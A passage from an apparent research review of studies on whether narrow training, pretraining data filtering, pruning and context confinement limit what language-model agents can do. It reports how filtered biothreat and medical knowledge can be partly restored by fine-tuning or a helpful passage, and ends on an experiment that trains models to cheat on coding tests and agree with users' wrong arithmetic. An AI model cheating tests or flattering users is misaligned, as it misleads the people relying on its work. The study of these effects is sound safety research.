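The worst result in the table is the 7B model's fall from 28.6 to 10.3 in WebShop after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the list of available actions that BabyAI gives the agent at every step. They argue that the agent came to rely on the list and then struggled to produce valid actions in environments that don't provide one.

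That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The 3B model trained in BabyAI had the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5. The same narrow environment damaged different abilities in two models from the same family, and a developer could not have predicted which ones from the environment alone.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses much more consistently. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory with tasks similar to ALFWorld's but harder).

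The model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised its success rate in WebShop to 34.4%, but even extensive training produced no progress in SciWorld, which is an example of the coverage condition in an agent. The researchers therefore made a second starting model by fine-tuning Llama on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. The table shows that model's success rates, in per cent, before and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning in each environment.

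| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, by an average of about 4 points, while scores inside it rose by an average of 36 points. Because the outside scores were low to begin with, the models lost about a fifth of their initial success there.

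How well a model retains a skill seems to depend on how it learned it. The first starting model had learned WebShop in only twenty steps, and its score there fell from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban. The second model's fine-tuning data included WebShop, and its score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% after training in Sokoban. But fine-tuning on demonstrations did not protect skills that the data left out. Training in WebShop left the first model's Sokoban score at about 13% but cut the second model's from 14.1% to 9.0%.

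It isn't clear why Xi and colleagues saw small gains on average where Liu and colleagues saw losses. The models come from different families. Xi and colleagues' models also had no earlier practice as agents in these environments, so they may have had more to gain from learning simple things like writing valid commands. In both experiments, training that added tens of points in one environment led to very small gains or to losses in the others.

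### Why some environments do less damage

Liu and colleagues found that training did not transfer best from realistic environments, or from those that resembled the test. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve manipulating objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it to 13.0%. Sokoban "transfers well" here in the sense that it reduced the score less than ALFWorld did, though it still reduced it slightly more than WebShop did.

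Across all the tests, training in SciWorld did the least damage, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues explain this order by how much the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters, and how much planning a task needs, measured in steps per attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures. WebShop needs little planning, and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read, with descriptions averaging about 1,600 characters compared with about 2,900 to 3,100 in the other environments.

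With only four environments, many other properties would fit the order equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning is also rather crude because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it largely reflects how often the starting model fails.

The evidence about information is better because the researchers changed how much of it the agent saw. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text, such as that the wall was blue or that a monitor in the room was showing a shopping page. The task and the rewards stayed the same. For all three training environments they tried, and from both starting models, the total score in the other environments was higher with the added text. After training in WebShop, for example, the second model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld with the added text and 17.0% without it. An agent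 that has to pick out what matters from a cluttered description is probably less able to rely on quirks of the environment.

Clutter mostly just reduced the damage. Of the 15 scores outside the training environment, only that one ended up higher than it started.

Written reasoning had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues trained the second model in ALFWorld and let it reason in writing before each action, it succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks. When they trained and tested it without written reasoning, it succeeded in 1.0%. Yet the first model did slightly better in ALFWorld without reasoning, at 77% against 73%. This fits Ngo's argument that a system in a narrow domain can succeed using rules of thumb, and it suggests that a developer could produce a narrow agent by training it to act without reasoning. However, models trained in WebShop without reasoning did better at Sokoban than those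 trained with it. And because the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, some of their failures may come from the test conditions and not from what they learned.

Longer training increased the average loss in other environments. Doubling the steps in Sokoban raised the gain there from 36 to 68 points and the average loss elsewhere from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Training in SciWorld for 240 steps instead of 150 raised the average loss elsewhere from 2.2 to 4.0 points. Commercial training runs are far longer, so losses measured after 150 steps may understate the effect of heavy specialisation.

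### Adding more environments

If an agent trained in a single environment learns mostly skills that work only there, a developer who wants a general agent can train it in many. Testing agents in new environments as the number of training environments grows shows how narrow the training has to be to limit them.

The best evidence from a large model is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The company had trained an earlier version of the model by reinforcement learning, with coding and web search as the only agent environments. It then trained a copy of the new model, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, only on synthetic tasks. An AI agent had written these tasks, along with the tools and databases they needed. One task is to plan a three-day trip that repeats no hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a meal budget that depends on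 the price of the hotel. The set has 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. DeepSeek kept only tasks the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

DeepSeek tested the models on three benchmarks of general tool use, in which an agent works through unfamiliar software or deals with simulated customers. Training on the synthetic tasks improved the results substantially. Training on coding and search didn't improve them at all, even though DeepSeek has far more tasks of those two kinds, with about 75,000 in the final model's training. Coding and search are rich environments and two of the main areas in which companies train agents, but even at this scale, practice in them did not produce a better general-purpose agent. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version differed in other ways too. For instance, its training also included reasoning problems, although one would expect those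 to help.

DeepSeek changed both the amount and variety of training data. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts at tasks with tools. In one series, they kept the number of examples at 12,000 and expanded the set of tools from one subject, finance, to four by adding medicine, biology and one other subject. In the other, they used only web research tasks, with just a search tool and a browser, and raised the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000.

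Training on varied data gave better results on unfamiliar benchmarks than training on web research, even with a quarter as many examples. Adding more web research examples mainly made the model better at web research, and on most of the other benchmarks the gap between the two kinds of training widened as the web research dataset grew. The average score was 32.2 after training on 48,000 varied examples and 22.5 after training on 48,000 web research examples, with the same stronger model to imitate in both cases.

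Chen and colleagues also tested which kind of variety matters. Giving the model new combinations of the same finance tools helped somewhat, but the benefit soon levelled off. Adding new types of tools helped more and for longer. Reinforcement learning after the imitation training added 4.6 points when the tools came from one domain and 5.6 when they came from four. The levelling off is mildly reassuring for a developer trying to keep an agent narrow, because it suggests that thousands of new tasks with the same few tools should not make the agent much more general.

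*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, extends the curve much further, to 1,978 training environments. Agents built these environments by collecting real data from the web and writing tools to work with it. The average score on tests of database work, web search, long exchanges involving tools, and airline customer service rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments, with particularly large gains between 10 and 100 and between 100 and 500.

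About half of the total gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Factors other than the number of environments could also have helped. The models in *Agent-World* were trained to imitate 40,000 attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and it isn't clear whether the amount of training data stayed the same as environments were added. After training in nearly 2,000 environments, the larger of the two models, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in only 4.4% of tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, the same rate as before training.

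The number of environments is a poor measure of breadth. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in 85 environments and compared them with published models from two other projects, which used 191 and 526. The table shows the average score across four tool-use benchmarks for versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
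| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The model trained in the most environments did slightly worse than one with no such training. Within *EnvFactory*, increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 and then to 85 improved results at every model size, though the last increase helped less. More environments of the same quality seem to help, but a few dozen well-made ones can help more than several hundred others.

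The AWM environments did badly in this comparison but may still be useful in other training recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an openly documented recipe that uses about 1,000 of them, after filtering out tasks with no evidence of a solution. This stage comes before the rest of the agent training because the later stages assume some general skill with tools, and the paper reports that the stage provided that skill.

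### Narrow content and general procedures

The variety of tools in a training environment is different from the variety of its subject matter. An environment that contains nothing about the real world can still teach a skill that works there.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds generated by simple rules. Each world has its own set of articles written from templates, which the agent has to search to answer questions that take several steps. For example, to find out where someone's employer was born, it first has to look up who the employer is. Although these worlds share no facts with the real one, agents trained in them improved on real search benchmarks, and on newer benchmarks they often did better than agents trained on real-world data. The number of steps in the questions mattered more than other kinds of complexity.

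Training a search agent only on invented people and places would not keep it harmless, because it would still learn how to search, and pretraining and the search tool would supply the real facts. Narrow content limits an agent only if the procedure it learns is useless elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles come closer to meeting this condition, since few other tasks involve pushing boxes around a grid.

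Some evidence also suggests that knowledge of how environments work transfers to new environments more easily than the ability to act in them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learn to predict an environment's response to an agent's action, such as what a computer will print after a command. Training one of these models only on command-line terminals raised its score on terminals from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software.

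Relative to the gain in the training environment, these gains are much larger than those Xi and colleagues found for acting. They also appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave. It seems more likely that the model already knew much about all four kinds of environment from earlier training, and that practice on one brought that knowledge out. If so, the result resembles the effect of training on a single mathematics problem. It also fits the earlier evidence that agents often understand their situation better than they act on it.

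### Competence that never develops and competence that disappears

These experiments bear on two questions that tend to be grouped together as "generalization": whether narrow training makes an agent competent in environments where it did not train, and whether it removes competence the agent already had. A proposal to limit AI systems could rely on narrow training failing to add competence elsewhere or on it removing existing competence, but these offer different kinds of protection.

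The evidence fairly consistently suggests that narrow training adds little competence elsewhere. The average gain was about 3 points in the experiment with five environments, and DeepSeek's training on code and search did not improve general tool use. In a small-scale parallel to companies that specialise a model in programming, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on software tasks. Its score on a standard coding benchmark rose from 10.8 to 19.5, while its average gain across eight other test scores was about 1 point.

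Training does sometimes transfer between environments that share a skill, and a few other results are more mildly positive. *State2State* (2026) trains agents to bring about particular states of an environment instead of completing human-written tasks. It reports promising transfer between environments, including ALFWorld and SciWorld. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on sequences of related tasks so that it learns to use experience from one task in the next, and reports "a certain degree" of improvement in unseen domains. Both methods aim to teach something more general than one set of tasks, so their results are weaker evidence about the unintended effects of ordinary narrow training.

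Narrow training sometimes removes competence, but usually only part of it. The largest loss in Chen and colleagues' tests is on MedAgentBench, where an agent works with a simulated hospital's patient records. The original Qwen3-8B succeeded in 38.4% of tasks. The version trained on software fell to 14.2%, and a version that other researchers had trained for web research fell to 17.8%.

MedAgentBench requires the agent to write raw web requests to the records system, while most other tests use a standard format for calling tools. A model that has written thousands of calls in one format may keep using it, so these models' results don't show that they forgot how to look up a patient. The version that Chen and colleagues trained on varied tools had not practised raw web requests either, but it reached 57.3%. Its training may have taught it to read the instructions for each new set of tools instead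 of assuming that they all worked alike.

The drop in WebShop scores after training on BabyAI could have a similar cause. If the model fails only because it expects a list of actions, adding one to the prompt could restore much of its ability. The ability would then be latent, but we can't tell from average scores alone.

Retraining experiments provide some indirect evidence. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment until it stopped improving and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The model generally did at least as well in the second environment as a model trained only there, so the earlier narrow training had not made it harder to train. It also kept most of what it had learned in the first environment. For example, its WebShop score was 86.5 after training in WebShop and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. Training in all five environments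 one after another worked about as well as training in them all at once.

A developer can therefore broaden a narrow agent by training it in more environments, while preserving most of its existing abilities. Narrow training limits the agent only as long as nobody does this, and adding environments takes little effort when simple rules can generate them.

### Changes within the same job

An agent can also do worse at the job it was trained for when the details change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a controlled setting to vary users' requests, the available tools, the form of the tools' responses and the subject matter. Agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning both got worse, to varying degrees. As a remedy, they propose adding disturbances to the training examples, much as Liu and colleagues added clutter.

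This kind of narrowness does little for safety, since it makes an agent less reliable without restricting it to its job. It also makes low scores in held-out environments harder to interpret, because a new environment often comes with an unfamiliar harness, the software that shows the agent observations and carries out its commands.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model solved between 72% and 74% of a benchmark of real software bugs in several different harnesses. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it scored 46.4% in one harness and 39.3% in another, called Terminus. Terminus passes the results of commands to the model as user messages, and DeepSeek's software deletes the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. DeepSeek therefore had to run the model without its thinking mode in Terminus, so the 7-point gap is not evidence of what the model had or hadn't learned.

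Differences in test set-up can even reverse a result. Both *Agent-World* and Xu and colleagues tested EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model, apparently the same published version, on simulated customer service for a telephone company. *Agent-World* reported that EnvScaler's training raised the success rate from 18.0% to 32.7%, while Xu and colleagues found that the training lowered it from 21.9% to 15.8%. Since results can differ this much, a gain or loss of 3 or 4 points on one benchmark means very little, and the consistent pattern across many pairs of environments is much better evidence.

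### Small models and simple worlds

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, while the model Cursor started from has about a trillion. The 3B and 7B models that Xi and colleagues trained improved by nearly the same amount on average outside the training environment, but two small models can't establish a trend. *State2State* warns that its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, do not cover the scale of the most advanced systems.

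Training in one environment could transfer better or worse in larger models than in smaller ones. Larger models know more and may better represent what different tasks have in common, so a habit learned in one environment might spread further. They may also have less to learn, because their earlier training already includes many examples of agents at work. In that case, narrow training would add little in other environments, but only because the model already had the general competence. DeepSeek's result is the main reason to think that weak transfer also occurs in larger models, and it is a single comparison by one company.

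By Ngo's criteria, ALFWorld and BabyAI are much closer to the ideal narrow environment than coding is, because an agent chooses from a small set of commands and an attempt lasts a few dozen steps at most. These text games should therefore show the limiting effect at its strongest, which makes the losses and weak transfer less surprising and less informative about coding agents. It also makes it more significant that Liu and colleagues' models kept most of the modest ability they started with, even after specialising in a text game or a simulated shop.

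## Experiments that change the pretraining

Most of the models in the experiments so far were already pretrained, usually on data the researchers could not inspect. If broad pretraining is what stops a narrow environment from limiting a model, then the same narrow training should have a different effect on a model with less of that pretraining, or a different kind. To test this, researchers have to pretrain models from scratch, sometimes hundreds of times. Because this is expensive, nearly all the models in these experiments are far smaller than commercial ones.

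### How much pretraining reinforcement learning needs

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems, without showing them any worked solutions.

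A copy saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and about 18% afterwards. The 18% is inflated, because the researchers left out runs that never improved, as happened with some copies saved before 10 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens on, though, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Narrow training can evidently build on a model long before its pretraining is finished, at least when a fifth of the pretraining data covers the same subject.

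Competition problems were harder to improve on, so Bansal and colleagues tried either pretraining a model four times as large on the same data or pretraining one of the original size with an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from that training than the small one. The extra data substantially increased the gain. A copy's success rate within a few attempts before reinforcement learning also predicted its performance afterwards fairly well, as expected from the coverage condition.

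The study also gives evidence on whether narrow training removes abilities. On six tests unrelated to mathematics, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the saved copies raised both ordinary accuracy and pass@32, and pass@32 fell only when supervised fine-tuning came first. Bansal and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of rare solutions, which Yue and colleagues had reported, to supervised fine-tuning. They may be right, but Yue and colleagues used many more than 32 attempts.

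### Different mixtures, same narrow training

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, varied the kind of data instead. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text plus different amounts of three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM gives its solutions as short Python programs, another collection uses code in a different style, and the third uses ordinary prose. The researchers then trained every model by reinforcement learning on the same grade-school problems and tracked which format it used.

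Within one pass through the problems, nearly all of a model's answers were in a single format, although the reward depended only on the final number. This was usually the most accurate format. In one small model, 62% of the answers started out in the second code style and 28% in TinyGSM's, and training moved the model to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. A model pretrained on twice as much of the second collection started with similar proportions, and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but the same reinforcement learning moved this model to the second style. It ended up worse at mathematics than the first model.

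Larger models trained on the same mixtures preferred prose. So neither the environment nor the starting proportions, which a developer could have measured, determined which habit the model settled on.

The mixture also affected how well the models did on harder problems they had not trained on. When TinyGSM was the only collection of solved problems in the mixture, reinforcement learning raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition problems from 4.8% to 9.6%. When the mixture also included the prose collection, which contains problems of a similar kind, the score rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. Across five mixtures, reinforcement learning added between 4 and 10 points, while differences in pretraining data changed the starting score by up to 30 points.

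Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much exposure a model needs. They used invented arithmetic problems, each a chain of simple operations told as a story. The same chain can be set in a zoo, with animals, or in a school, with teachers. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, plus a small amount of data from a second setting, limited to its simplest problems. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of every length, half in each setting.

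Reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in the second setting when that setting was absent from pretraining or made up 0.1% of it. When the setting made up 1%, the trained model could solve even problems with 20 operations there, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two.

This was more than a failure to generalize, because half of the reinforcement learning took place in the second setting. The model could already do the same arithmetic in the first setting but still couldn't begin to learn it in the second, presumably because it almost never produced a correct solution that could be rewarded. This is the strongest evidence here that a gap in pretraining can limit what a model learns from an environment, even when the developer wants it to learn. The gap has to be nearly complete, though, and a larger model might need much less than 1% exposure.

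In a second experiment, on difficulty, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. Within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable but did not raise pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, did raise it, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had been almost entirely unable to solve. This matches Qu's distinction between amplifying solutions a model already has and teaching it to combine its skills.

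### Models that look the same and learn differently

A developer who controls the pretraining data exactly may still not control the effects of later narrow training. Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*).

The data consist of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appears only as a code, without its coordinates, so the model has to learn something like a map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In every fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test mixed the two groups.

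The 278 models finished pretraining with nearly equal losses (a measure of prediction error), all within a 5% band. Their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of them scored in the range that the researchers count as failure. Yet the typical model got 89% on new examples of the kind it had trained on. Models that failed the mixed test did as well on these examples as models that passed, so anyone who checked only this score and the pretraining loss would have seen little difference between them. Changing the random order of the fine-tuning data usually affected mixed-test accuracy much less than changing the pretraining did.

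The difference seems to come from the internal map. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates inside the model, accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. When they trained two of the poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27% and 28%. Training a poor model to imitate only the good model's outputs did not improve accuracy.

Some models were also pretrained on data in which no statement related a city in the Americas to a city anywhere else. These models formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs passed the mixed test. Adding the missing statements after pretraining did not help in any of 25 runs. A safety-minded developer would want a limit this firm, but it isn't permanent. Copying in the internal activity of a model that had seen mixed data joined the two maps well enough for a model with separate maps to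 do better than chance.

Cities and angles are very different from language, but there is related evidence from real language models. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on invented facts that depended on real ones. In one case, they labeled European places "crab" and Asian places "zebra", with no explanation. A model that has learned the label for Paris can use what it knows about geography to guess the label for Munich.

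How well the new labels generalized depended mostly on how the model stored the original fact. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze tested whether a linear classifier could read the answer (here, the continent) from the model's internal activity. Across 70 kinds of fact, the classifier's accuracy predicted how well the new labels generalized, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in each model. The correlation remained strong after they controlled for how well the model could state the original facts. They did not change the pretraining, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that testing what a model knows by asking it questions is a poor way to predict where the effects of narrow training will spread.

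### Removing a subject from pretraining

Developers can filter pretraining data to create gaps that serve as a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter searched for a list of terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They measured the effect with questions about relatively harmless knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

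The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on one version of the test. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, while existing methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those methods, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

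This is a large difference in the amount of information needed to bring an ability out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had obtained strong performance on some tasks by adding 151 kilobytes of information to pretrained models, whereas 300 million tokens, roughly a gigabyte of text, was not enough here. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is still a small amount. It is about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. They suspect that someone who tried harder would be limited mainly by a lack of good data rather than computing power.

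When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions they could not answer from memory. They had still learned to read and draw conclusions, because the filter left the rest of their pretraining data unchanged. Adding a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining largely stopped them from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read them too, so the model might add little. This is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many passages.

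Removing whole documents is crude, because an otherwise useful or harmless article may contain a dangerous paragraph or fact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents, which suggests that a model can learn from fragments a document filter would miss.

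Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology and everything else. They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens, replaced those tokens with a placeholder, and pretrained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one produced the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not.

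The effect of filtering grew with model size, which matters for whether it could work on commercial models. But the effect also became easier to undo by one measure. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they caught up with unfiltered ones, larger models needed less of this training relative to their pretraining. A leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining showed the same pattern more strongly. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with that method needed one-thirteenth as much training to catch up as a model pretrained with token filtering. Rathi and Radford also warn that the growth in filtering's effect could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a subject from the few examples that slip through or from examples in a prompt.

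Token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After the same brief training in refusing medical questions, the filtered model refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Rathi and Radford think this is because the filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. However, it could not distinguish well between two branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily teach it to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

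The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, used this kind of filtering to exclude viruses that can infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. But Evo 2's weights are public, so anyone can train it further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests the exclusion by fine-tuning the model on the missing kind of data and measuring how far its abilities extend afterwards.

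Neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models by reinforcement learning, so their results concern what a model can relearn from text, not what it might discover by trial and error. The experiment with two story settings suggests that reward alone would restore little if the gap left by filtering were nearly complete, though in practice a developer would seldom know whether it was.

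Filtering also seems better suited to removing knowledge than dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that fine-tuning them to behave badly was not consistently harder than with unfiltered models. They tentatively suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. If so, agentic competence would probably be hard to filter out too. A developer can list the documents that teach virology, but it's much less obvious which ones teach a model to make a plan or check its work, and removing all of them might leave little useful training data.

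### Narrow skills that need broad data

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found that skipping broad pretraining and training a model from scratch on its one job can make that job far harder to learn.

The task uses strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple subtasks, the network has to determine whether the number of ones at four particular positions is odd or even, which is called the parity of those positions. Each subtask has its own four positions among 64, and the network isn't told which they are. A few extra bits at the start of the string indicate which subtask to do. When all four are switched on at once, the network has to give the parity of all 16 positions together.

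The combined task is easy for a network that can already do the simple tasks. If the four groups contain two, three, one and four 1s, their parities are even, odd, odd and even. Two of the parities are odd, so the total, ten, is even. The network needs only the four earlier answers to work this out, not the 16 original bits.

Without those answers the task is extremely hard, because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 does no better than chance, since the last bit can flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Practice on the simple subtasks divides the search into four much smaller ones, each for four positions.

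Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and combined tasks. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, and most of those needed only about 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it, even though they saw just as many examples of it in each training step. Extra practice on the combined task therefore does not explain why the mixture helped.

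If real skills depend on one another in this way, a developer may need broad data to get a good specialist, and the specialist will then have other skills too. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how common such strong effects are in practice. They note that a self-driving car doesn't need to be trained on internet text first. Bengio and colleagues also gave self-driving cars as one example of safer narrow agents, so the proposal may work best for jobs of that kind. It looks less promising for programming, where understanding a request depends on language and often on knowledge of the business the program is for.

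### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

A developer could instead train a network broadly and remove the unwanted skills afterwards. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of making a small, specialized network from a large general one. In distillation, the developer trains a small network on the large network's outputs for the chosen task. In pruning, the developer deletes the parts of the large network that seem to matter least for the task, then trains what is left to repair the damage.

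Pruning worked better than distillation. In a test with handwritten digits, the small network had to recognise only the even ones, with 97% accuracy. Pruned networks reached this with fewer training examples than distilled ones of the same size, and only pruning worked consistently with fewer than 25 neurons. In a later test with small language models for predicting Python code, pruning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took much less data than distilling a new one from a larger Llama. The comparison includes only the data used after the general model exists, which is a fair measure for a developer who can download one.

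A smaller model isn't necessarily narrower, though. Michaud and colleagues did not test what their pruned language models could do besides predict Python, but one of their results suggests the models might still be able to do quite a lot. Deleting parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the method had apparently not separated the neurons used for Python from the rest.

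The same difficulty appeared more directly in the parity networks. Each network was trained on two unrelated families of subtasks, then pruned as heavily as possible while keeping its skill at one of them. A little retraining often brought back part of the other skill, because the two shared neurons. The result varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

An extra step solved this in the toy networks. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted task while penalising it for using many neurons, which shrank the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. When they tried the same penalty on the Llama model, it made pruning less damaging at first, but pruning and retraining without it was more efficient overall. A developer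 who wanted only an efficient Python model would therefore skip the step that removed the other skill in the toy networks.

Whether such a separation is possible in a large language model depends on what makes the model general. If it has learned many separate mechanisms for different kinds of task, a developer could in principle keep only those a job requires. Michaud and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that intelligence comes from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything. In that case, a specialist as strong as the general model would need the same algorithm, and could apply it to other jobs once someone supplied the knowledge. The random pruning result doesn't show which possibility is true, because even separate mechanisms could be spread across the same neurons.

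## Attempts to confine a broadly pretrained model to one job

Training on narrow data doesn't reliably make a model narrow, so some researchers try to limit the model directly. They try to keep a learned behavior from spreading beyond the context where the model learned it, train the model to refuse everything outside its job, filter its answers, or make it hard to retrain for anything else. Nearly all of these methods leave the model's other abilities in its weights, so their effectiveness depends on how hard those abilities are to reach.

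### Why some behaviors stay in their training context

OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for using creature metaphors while playing a nerdy persona, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations where they didn't belong. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this case and ask why some behaviors spread to other contexts while others stay where the model learned them.

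In their experiments, a context is a system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user's request. They used 15 system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant", one describing a playful mentor, and a string of random characters. They started from two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, and cheating on coding tests. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of prompt, starting model and behavior, 120 in total.

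They define the narrowness of a behavior learned in context c as

Δ(c) = B(c) − average of B(c′) over the other contexts c′

where B is how often the model shows the behavior. For example, after Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under others. The narrowness is 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 points. If it had never mentioned goblins under the other prompts, the narrowness would have been 56.0. A model that never learned the behavior at all would score zero, so the measure is only useful alongside the rate in the training context.

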